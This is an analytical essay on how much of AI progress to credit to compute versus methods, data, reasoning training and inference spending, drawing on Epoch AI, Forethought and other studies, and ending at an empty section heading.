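Giving credit in the order that things happened would avoid the compromise, but there is good reason to reject this rule as a measure of how much ideas matter, because an inventor would lose all credit by having the idea too early. Developers already had the compute for Gopher when DeepMind worked out the better balance, so in a case like Chinchilla the method would get 25 of the 45 points. Convolutional networks existed decades before the chips that trained AlexNet, so in a case like theirs the compute would get all 45 points and the method none, even though the scores could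 be identical in both cases.

### The case for compute and the case for methods

The best-known argument for crediting compute is Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over seventy years of AI research and saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which was satisfying and helped for a while. Then general methods that could use much more computation, mainly search and learning, overtook those programs by a wide margin. Because computation kept getting cheaper, a method that could use more of it would eventually beat one that couldn't.

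On this view, the ideas that last are valuable because they turn compute into results, and many of them are simple. A commenter on Wentworth's post uses Sutton's argument to claim that scarce compute also pushes researchers towards small hand-made adjustments with no lasting value. The commenter imagines that computers had stopped improving in 2011, when a new high-end graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory. It is hard to believe that researchers would still have produced everything since then at half the speed, including a GPT-4 trained on 2011 hardware. But the example shows only that compute was necessary, not that it was enough.

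Sutton's essay also gives some support to the view that the choice of method matters. It advises researchers to work on search and learning instead of encoding what they know, which would be pointless advice if all methods did equally well with enough compute. The approaches he criticized did not succeed even with vast compute.

The strongest evidence that methods matter is that developers sometimes gain little from compute they use badly. By DeepMind's formula, MT-NLG gained almost nothing over Gopher from 70% more compute. Karpathy recalls that in about 2011 progress seemed to be limited mainly by algorithms, and that he wouldn't have known what to do with a computer ten times larger. He thinks GPT-3 reversed this by showing that training a bigger model was enough to make it better at many practical tasks. After that, he would have known exactly how to use the larger computer, and better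 algorithms became a bonus. If he is right, the relative importance of algorithms and compute depends on whether the field already has a method that can make good use of more compute, and it took years of work on methods to produce one.

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if it isn't generally better than its rivals. Hardware well suited to neural networks took decades to arrive. Engineers had developed graphics chips for video games, and these happened to be very good at the large matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

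The ideas behind AlexNet were mostly in place before the chips were, but Hooker's argument is about the kind of compute, and a FLOP count measures only the amount. A method that runs badly on graphics chips may never be tested properly, however many chips a lab owns. The earlier-compute test therefore has no single answer, because the computers of 1989 differed from those of 2012 in design as well as speed. Comparisons between methods have the same limitation. When researchers find that one architecture needs less compute than another, they have usually tuned both on hardware that the field chose because it suited the methods already in use.

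## Better training data and the category it belongs in

Chinchilla improved on Gopher mainly by training on more text. Developers can also train on better text, but the usual accounting classifies that improvement differently. Training a model with 1 billion parameters (N) on 20 billion tokens (D) takes 6 × N × D = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the developer adds another 20 billion tokens, training compute doubles, and the improvement predicted by the scaling law counts as compute-driven. If the developer instead replaces the original tokens with 20 billion better ones, the FLOP count stays the same and the whole improvement goes into the residual.

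A larger collection of text can also help at fixed compute. Training on 5 billion tokens four times takes as many operations as training on 20 billion different tokens once, but after about four passes the model learns less and less from each further pass. Developers will have to choose between repeating text and finding more of it more often, because web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

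Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) separates the quantity of data from its quality and coverage. Higher-quality data show the same skills at a higher level, as in expert solutions to hard mathematics problems. Data with better coverage show skills the old data lacked, such as the steps of building a financial model where the old data had only finished spreadsheets. Improving quality or coverage does not change the FLOP count.

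### The argument for a third category

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters should count compute, algorithms and data separately. He thinks the term "algorithmic progress" misrepresents what has driven the field, because few changes to architectures or optimisers have had a massive effect.

His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He says their architectures and training set-ups are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs vastly better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to the tasks used to test models. He also expects that a model of GPT-4's size would do substantially worse on every benchmark if it were trained on data like GPT-3's, even with as many tokens as GPT-4 had. Nobody has released such a model, so people can easily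 mistake the effect of better data for an effect of scale.

Millidge compares the improvement in models' benchmark scores to the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next. Newer models were trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, so they do better on tests made of similar questions. Llama 2 probably still retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures that. Part of the measured efficiency gain may therefore come from a closer match between training data and tests. Such a gain is useful when the tests resemble work people want done, but it is a narrower achievement than learning more from any given text.

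Millidge presents no detailed measurements and concedes that his case is "theoretically just vibes". The comparison with Qwen3 cannot isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better. He also points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that sell labelled data, each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from big AI labs as far as he can tell. This revenue shows that labs value the data, but it doesn't measure how much training compute the data saves.

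He proposed a test that would train a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on 2022 data and 2025 data separately, with the same compute for each run. He would bet heavily that the datasets matter more than the recipes.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven datasets

Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026), writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, ran a larger version of this experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one public model recipe, which covers the architecture, optimiser, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered with a trained classifier.

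Crossing the two lists separates changes that developers usually make together. For instance, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the released OLMo-2 models also benefited from extra copies of good web documents and from synthetic mathematics text. Patel and Han could train the OLMo-2 recipe on OpenWebText instead.

Patel and Han used five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they varied the model's size to find the best balance between parameters and tokens, and they repeated the runs behind their scaling curves with at least three random seeds. Every run used the same tokenizer and 2,048-token sequences. Because the training datasets differed, they compared models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, rather than by loss. They then calculated how much less compute the newer recipe or dataset needed to reach the older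 one's score.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

The first two gains are for 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the figure of 15 comes from compounding the joint yearly rate. By this measure, better data saved about three times as much compute as better recipes.

To test whether the gains from recipes and datasets depend on each other, Patel and Han trained a model on each of the 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then predicted each score by adding one number for the recipe and one for the dataset to the overall average. These predictions explained 88% of the variation in scores. The other 12% includes interactions and noise, and they ran each combination only once. They conclude that the gains are mostly independent.

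That conclusion applies to scores more than to compute. If the compute savings were independent, they would multiply to 12.0 × 3.7 = 44, about three times the joint gain of 15. Effects can add up in points without multiplying in compute, because an extra point takes more compute on some parts of the curve than on others. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and dataset, changing the data first gives a factor of 12, but changing the data second gives only 15/3.7, or about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data account for 92% of the joint gain if changed first and 52% if changed second.

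The ranking of datasets also depends on the test. The Pile, which draws on 22 sources including medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that such material may not help with OLMES questions, which are in ordinary English prose. They expect very different data to do well on tests of coding or problem-solving.

Patel and Han's experiment is also very small. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses about 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText is big enough. The factor of 12 therefore reflects the quality of the text and leaves out most of the benefit of more text. The experiment also did not test synthetic or expert-written data, which are central to Millidge's argument.

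The recipe gain may be too low for a different reason. Large runs can fail because training becomes unstable or the chips run out of memory, and many inventions prevent these failures without saving operations in a small run. Patel and Han think preventing these failures was the main contribution of research on models, so they warn against concluding that such research mattered less than data. They also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they expect the uncertainty about the recipes to exceed their error bars. These omissions help explain why their joint gain of 1.57-fold a year is so far below the threefold estimate from Ho and colleagues' statistical study.

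### Filtering with more compute

Patel and Han suspect that good data matter less for large models than for small ones, because a large model can take in a lot of useless text and still have room to learn the useful parts.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found this pattern in experiments on Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages from which most such datasets come. They made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens. The loosest filter removed documents with too few common English words and kept about half the text. The strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. The researchers trained models of several sizes on each version, in some cases for many passes, and measured the loss on three other collections of text.

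The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough, beating all five filters in models of 330 million parameters or more. This required both a large model and long training. In a model of 15 million parameters, there was no sign that unfiltered text would ever overtake the four looser filters.

Even deliberately damaged text helped the larger models. Mohri and colleagues added web documents with the words in random order, and after about 11 billion tokens of training, a 330-million-parameter model usually did better than it did without them. Scrambling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" together. The researchers expect plausible false statements to do real harm, but a small search of Common Crawl found far more documents that supported the correct answers to test questions than contradicted them.

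The gain from filtering thus shrinks with scale, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows. A filter can save compute in a small run, save nothing at some larger scale, and beyond that make the model worse by removing text it could have used.

The point at which unfiltered text overtakes filtered text depends on how much text is available. A model with 1 billion parameters had to be trained on the 670-million-token sample for about one pass before unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb, one of the stricter filters. With a 10-billion-token sample, this took about ten passes. Mohri and colleagues project that for all of Common Crawl before 2023, a pool of 240 trillion tokens, it would happen at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current pretraining runs, so they expect filtering to remain important while compute is scarce. The projection is rough,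 since the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample they tested.

With strict filters, developers may run out of training data sooner. The full DCLM-Baseline dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, but a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion at Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

DCLM-Baseline comes from DataComp-LM, a public benchmark that holds the training recipe fixed and changes only the data. In its comparisons, most datasets differed in efficiency by at most a factor of 3, which is the amount *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* allows for better data. Patel and Han's factor of 12 is larger partly because they deliberately compared a 2019 dataset with one from 2025. Neither factor comes from a frontier-sized run. If filtering helps less in larger runs and recipes help more, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 would shrink and could reverse.

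### Data selection as a method

Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts data in a category of its own, but readers replied that much data work is algorithmic. One pointed out that FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of educational web pages, was filtered by an algorithm rather than assembled by hand. Another argued that better synthetic data come from better algorithms. AlphaGo Zero produced all of its training data by playing Go against itself, and most people would call that an algorithmic advance.

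Byrnes cared more about what the published rates include than about the label. He argued that Ho and colleagues' estimate leaves out most of the benefit of better data because it is based on how well models predict a fixed set of texts. The estimate does include improvements in data quality, but the method cannot separate better data from better use of the same data. Both points can be right, because better data can improve models' answers to exam questions much more than it improves their predictions of Wikipedia articles.

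Another exchange under the post shows how hard it is to classify a real gain. Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to reach the same score on a test of everyday reasoning. A commenter attributed this to better algorithms. Byrnes answered that it could equally be the data, because DeepMind's training collection contained about 20 times as much text from books. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

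A practical way to divide such cases is by what a competitor would need to copy the gain. A filter is like any other new method, because anyone who learns how it works can apply it to Common Crawl, which is public. The 4 million books DeepMind used are different, because a competitor who knows about them would still have to obtain them.

### Compute used to make the data

A FLOP count for the final training run also leaves out the compute used to prepare its data. *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes a filter that relies on quality scores from a large language model. Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens chosen by this filter did better on eight tests than models trained on a random selection. The filter also appeared to beat the one behind FineWeb-Edu, but the comparison was inconclusive because the two filters relied on different language models. Some of a filter's value may therefore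 come from the compute used to train the language model it relies on.

Running the judge can also take a lot of compute. Reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, compared with 6 for training on it. If a judge as large as the new model read the whole pool and the filter kept 1%, the judge would read 100 tokens for each one kept. Filtering would then take about 33 times (200/6) as much compute as training. Small classifiers, such as the one behind DCLM-Baseline, avoid most of this compute.

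Synthetic data and distillation can hide even more compute, because the developer first needs a model good enough to write the text or act as a teacher. Epoch AI's newsletter essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from Google's BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed 3% of BERT's training compute.

If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training DistilBERT took 3, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 100/3, or about 33, ignoring the small loss in capability. But training DistilBERT this way required BERT as a teacher. Including the teacher's compute brings the total to 103 units and reduces the gain to 100/103, or about 0.97, which is slightly worse than training BERT alone. If several students share the teacher, each student's total includes only part of the teacher's compute.

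| How the teacher's compute is counted | Units per student | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3 | 33 |
| Charged to one student | 103 | 0.97 |
| Shared by 10 students | 13 | 7.7 |
| Shared by 100 students | 4 | 25 |

Which row to use depends on the question. For a small developer who can use a teacher that somebody else has already trained, 33 is a fair measure of the saving. A frontier lab has no such teacher, so it can't multiply its effective compute by 33. The teacher's 100 units also already appear in the record as growth in compute, so counting the student's 33-fold gain as algorithmic progress would count those units in both categories.

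*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conclusion from a large set of distillation experiments. Distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will have many students, but only up to an amount of compute that rises with the student's size. If a teacher must be trained for a single student, ordinary training uses the compute better.

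Data work may depend more on compute as models improve. Filters and hired experts can supply examples of skills that people already have, but not demonstrations better than any human could give. Forethought expects that AI systems will have to produce those themselves, partly by thinking for much longer about each problem. Developers would then be using inference compute to make better training data, but the improvement would still appear in the residual if only the final training run's compute were counted.

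## Reasoning training and compute spent on answering

Like synthetic data, reasoning models depend on compute that the usual FLOP count can miss. These models learn, in an extra stage of training, to work through a problem in a long chain of text before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

That stage uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers with little compute.

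Outsiders don't know how much compute the reinforcement learning stage takes. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute on it for o3 as for o1, and guesses that o3's reinforcement learning took about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), assume that the early reasoning models, including o3, most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. Part of the gap may come from the units, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining and so takes more chip time per operation. The rest is a disagreement about whether the stage adds little compute or an amount comparable to pretraining.

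The finished model then uses compute for every answer. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) gives the rule of thumb that a single inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute. One answer therefore takes negligible compute compared with training, but a widely used model writes so many answers that together they often take more compute than its training did. A reasoning model also usually scores higher when it writes more, so the same amount of training compute can lead to many different scores.

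### Techniques expressed as training compute

Before reasoning models, developers got similar effects by adding techniques to a finished model. Davidson and colleagues reviewed these techniques in 2023 and converted each one's benefit into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), using published results rather than new experiments. They looked for cases where a technique improved a small model more than a known increase in size did, or let it beat a larger model. They then took the ratio of the two models' training compute as an estimate of the CEG or a lower bound on it.

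| Technique | Result behind the estimate | CEG | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (using a calculator, search and other tools) | A 6.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on facts and arithmetic | over 20 | unchanged |
| Chain of thought (a prompt to reason step by step) | Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM gained more on a maths test than it would have from growing to 540 billion | about 9 | up to 10 times |
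| Verification (a second model picks the best of 100 answers) | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 beat the 175-billion version on a maths test | over 26 | 200 times |
| LATS (a program that has the model search, test and revise) | GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with plain prompts on a coding test | over 10 | about 80 times |

In three of the four rows, the developer pays for the gain with extra inference compute, which the CEG ignores.

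The conversion also becomes unreliable where extra training compute barely improves the old method. On one question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the training compute, and LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, 39 points correspond to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. If a tenfold increase had added only 5 points, the same 39 points would correspond to a CEG of about 63 million.

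Davidson and colleagues ran into this problem with Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text. For this extra training combined with voting over many answers, their formula gave a CEG of 1,200,000 on one maths benchmark and 6 on another. They called some of these values implausibly high. Their estimate for chain of thought was probably also too high, because Google had trained every size of PaLM on the same amount of text, which left the largest version undertrained and easy to beat. A check with other models gave smaller gains. The CEG is meaningless for agents that browse the web or run code, since no amount of training lets a model do those things without the tools.

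The review is now mostly of historical interest. Developers now train models to reason, rewarding correct answers, rather than relying on a prompt to make them do it. Some of the other techniques have mattered less than the review suggested. Redwood Research judged in May 2025 that agent programs of this kind had so far added extremely little to models' general ability to do software engineering autonomously. Forethought, by contrast, thinks that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, combined with chains of thought, has probably been the largest leap in AI performance of the last few years.

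### The tenfold estimate for reasoning models

Ho and Berg applied the same conversion to that leap. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 probably started from. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1's CEG at its high setting was about 9. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

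Users can switch extended thinking on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model can be used to estimate how much of the gain comes from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking. Ho and Berg treated it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. On that assumption, the two contributed about equally, so if the total gain were a factor of 10, each would account for a factor of about 3.2.

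However, this division does not isolate the effect of training. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the "training" half comes from longer answers. With extended thinking on, it wrote another 10 to 20 times more. The estimate of 10 does not include any of this inference compute as an input.

It also leaves out the compute used for reasoning training. If that stage added 20% to pretraining compute, a tenfold gain over the old model would fall to 8.3-fold per unit of total training compute. If it used as much compute as pretraining, the gain would be fivefold.

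The curve introduces an error in the opposite direction. The later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. This makes compute look more productive than it was, so the curve underestimates the increase in compute needed to match o1's score. Ho and Berg also had few models to fit and had to guess which ones belonged together. For instance, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o.

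A factor of 10 is therefore a rough figure for a few tests in maths and science. Reasoning gave essentially no benefit on about 10% of a wider set of benchmarks. It helped little with guessing where a photograph was taken or with writing fiction. Most benchmarks have answers that are easy to check, which favours reasoning models, so the share of ordinary work that gains nothing could be higher.

### Fifteen points from 30 times more tokens

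A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of account matters. A model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. It solves 50% of a set of tasks when it writes 1,000 tokens per answer, and 65% when it writes 30,000. To reach 65% with 1,000-token answers, the developer would have had to train a larger model with ten times the training compute. If size and data grew in balance, that model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and use about 3.2 times as much compute per token.

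If we count only training compute, the score rises by 15 points with no change in input. The whole gain is therefore left in the residual and counted as algorithmic progress, with a CEG of 10.

If we count training and inference together, the result depends on how many answers the model will give.

| Answers | Total FLOP, original model with long answers | Total FLOP, larger model with short answers | CEG on total compute |
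|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 10 |
| 10 billion | 7.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 |
| 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.12 |

For a researcher who runs a million test questions, longer answers add almost nothing to total compute, so the gain still looks algorithmic. At 10 billion answers, longer answers raise total compute 5.8-fold and leave a CEG of 1.5. Compute then accounts for about 80% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Beyond roughly 17 billion answers, the larger model would have needed less total compute, so the longer answers count as a loss of efficiency even though they raised the score.

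A third way is to hold the cost per solved task fixed. The model writes 1,000/0.50 = 2,000 tokens per solved task with short answers and 30,000/0.65, or about 46,000, with long ones, which is 23 times as many. Long answers would therefore exceed the fixed cost, and the 15-point gain would not count as progress until the price of a token had fallen 23-fold. The credit would then go to whatever had made tokens cheaper.

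That average doesn't show how many tokens each additional solution takes. On 100 tasks, the model writes 2.9 million more tokens to solve 15 more of them, or about 193,000 tokens for each additional task solved. Using that many tokens would be wasteful for routine questions but well worth it for a mathematical proof that nobody could find before.

### How much inference compute replaces training compute

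The example's numbers are generous but realistic. The long answers take about 9.5 times as much inference compute as the larger model's short answers, and they cut training compute by a factor of 10. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 that, for most language tasks, a developer could make the same cut in training compute by spending 10 to 100 times more compute on each inference.

They expected inference compute to replace more training compute on some tasks. When a problem splits into steps, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute might replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. When a computer can easily check solutions, as with programs and formal proofs, a model can keep trying until one works, and a million times more inference compute might replace a thousandfold increase in training compute. Extra inference compute helps much less on tasks that depend on specific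 facts, because a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned.

The amount of extra search needed to replace training can also change with a program's skill. Villalobos and Atkinson tested programs that play the board game Hex and search ahead before each move. For weak programs, about 40 times more search replaced 10 times more training. Near perfect play, search could no longer replace training because the program needed both.

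Developers make the opposite trade when they train a small model on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla balance. According to DeepMind's scaling law, they can cut the compute per token about 5-fold by using about 16 times more compute for training.

These estimates predate reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared them with recent benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but these token counts differ by 14-fold. Smaller models also use less compute per token, so if the models trained with less compute were about a third of the size of the others, their answers would have taken only about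 4.5 times as much compute.

The analysis also found that scores level off as answers get longer, and that models with more training compute score higher at any token budget. Longer answers can therefore replace some training compute, but only up to a point. This evidence is observational, since the groups mix models from different companies, with different release dates and training recipes. A cleaner comparison uses gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model used about nine times the training compute and scored higher throughout. It also gained five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a hard programming benchmark. On an easier test of tool use, the smaller model gained more per token, so how much training compute longer answers can replace depends on the test.

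### What a fixed score costs, and what a fixed cost buys

Hans Gundlach, who led the MIT comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, has also tracked what answers cost in practice. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price at the time, using data from April 2024 to November 2025.

Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics benchmark. Some of this came from cheaper chips and some from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room for a markup. They then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining price decline was about 3-fold a year, which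 they call algorithmic progress.

This matches the familiar threefold rate for pretraining, but it measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall to distillation from ever better large models. The number also depends on picking the models with the best value. Across all open-weight models, the same calculation for GPQA Diamond gives 0.85, which means no measurable progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed.

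While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Each record took a larger model, a longer answer or both. To estimate the contribution of this extra spending, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the trend in scores twice, first with time alone and then with the cost of running the benchmark included. On GPQA Diamond, including cost reduced the estimated yearly gain among the best-value models from 1.30 to 0.68 on a log-odds scale, so roughly half of the progress was associated with higher spending on answers. On the mathematics benchmark, it reduced the gain much less, from 2.6 to 2.2.

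The "half" estimate is not robust. In an analysis of only the seven models that had set a new record on GPQA Diamond, adding cost did not change the trend at all. Seven models are too few to separate the effect of time from that of rising costs. Price is also an imperfect measure of inference compute. A larger model costs more per token partly because its developer used more compute to train it, so holding price fixed also removes some of the benefit of training compute.

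### Whether reinforcement learning needs large models

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may itself be effective only at scale. The simplest argument is that training needs some successful attempts to reinforce. Suppose a model gets 64 attempts at each problem. If it has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it will solve the problem at least once in 96% of cases. If its chance is 1 in 10,000, it will almost always fail all 64 times and learn nothing.

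Forethought adds that, according to several studies, small models trained this way learn too narrow a range of behaviour, and their performance levels off far below that of larger models. The older techniques also worked less well on small models. Davidson and colleagues noted that chain-of-thought prompts helped large models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

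The argument from success rates does not establish a fixed minimum size, because a developer can give a weak model easier problems. Reinforcement learning also taught programs to play Atari games and Go without any language model, so the method itself doesn't need one. But the knowledge and reasoning habits that a language model gains from pretraining may require scale. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities the pretrained model already had, in which case a poorly pretrained model would gain little. Others doubt it. Forethought calls the evidence for scale dependence suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right. Based on the studies, small models likely gain less, but nobody has published a curve of the gain against compute like the one for LSTMs and Transformers.

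To measure that curve, researchers would have to pretrain a family of models on the same data with the same recipe, varying only the compute. They would then apply reinforcement learning to each model, tuning the settings separately and trying several training budgets. Each model would need problems it sometimes solves, as well as a set shared by all the models, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of hard problems for the effect of model size. Researchers would also have to keep the models from learning from a stronger model's solutions, since the results would then depend partly on the stronger model's compute.

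For comparison, other copies would use the same amount of extra compute for further pretraining. Researchers would test all the models with equal inference compute per answer and calculate the CEG at each model size. If the CEG rose steadily with size, the method would be scale-dependent in the same sense as the Transformer. If it stayed near 1 up to some size and then held constant at a higher level, reinforcement learning would have a threshold but no growing advantage.

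The hardest part is choosing the test. Forethought argues that the main value of reinforcement learning probably lies in skills that carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task, but it knows of no accepted way to measure this. An experiment that tested only the types of problem used in training could give a clear result, but it would not measure how well skills carry over, which is the more important question.

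### The faster progress since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that this horizon also began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

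Reasoning models are the obvious explanation for the supposed turning point. The first of them appeared five months after it, but this is not a serious objection, because fitting two connected straight lines to a sudden jump in September can place the turning point some months before the jump. The scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain, which affects the estimate of the slower of the two rates.

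Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend on four measures by how well each predicted the results of later models. On three measures, the best trend used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving 2 to 3 times faster. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, though it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

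Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and non-reasoning models by 6. We can't treat the difference as the effect of reasoning, because once the leading labs had moved their best people and most of their new compute to reasoning models, progress in non-reasoning models no longer showed what those labs could have achieved without reasoning. Longer answers, more reinforcement learning and reasoning in text also arrived within a few months of one another, and the index can't separate their effects.

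The tenfold gain that Ho and Berg estimated could explain why reasoning models started higher, but not why they kept improving faster, because a single change of method raises the level only once. Something had to keep growing, and the compute used for reinforcement learning is a good candidate. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units, while reinforcement learning grows from 1 unit to 10 and then to 100 over three generations of models. Total training compute rises only from 101 to 110 and then to 200. An analyst who sees just the total would attribute most of the improvement to algorithms, though the developer got much of it by scaling one stage 100-fold.

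This growth can't last, because once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does. *METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Up to early September 2026, Epoch AI's index showed no such slowdown. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow within the budget, or longer answers and better methods were contributing more to progress than this explanation assumes.

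## The compute spent on discovering methods

Unlike reinforcement learning, the trial runs that researchers use to choose their methods don't count towards the final model's training compute. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute on trial runs and finds a recipe with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 3. It then trains its next model with 10 units, the same amount it used for the previous one. The usual split shows no growth in compute and a threefold algorithmic gain. Adding the 100 units to the total wouldn't solve the problem, because we still wouldn't know what the lab would have found with 50 units, or with none.

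### How much compute goes to trial runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of models it released. The total comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, which listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was writing off the research compute over several years, so Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the $1 billion.

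The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which works out to between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the high end is about a quarter of the $5 billion.

Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their research and development spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares that spending with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models.

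| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A company that follows the leaders can learn from them what works, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this and Z.ai's doesn't. But MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12% without that model family. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models from Ai2.

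The search for new methods probably took less than 90% of OpenAI's computing operations. The 90% is a share of spending, and it also covered synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who counted only final training runs would record better results from less compute.

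### Branwen's objection

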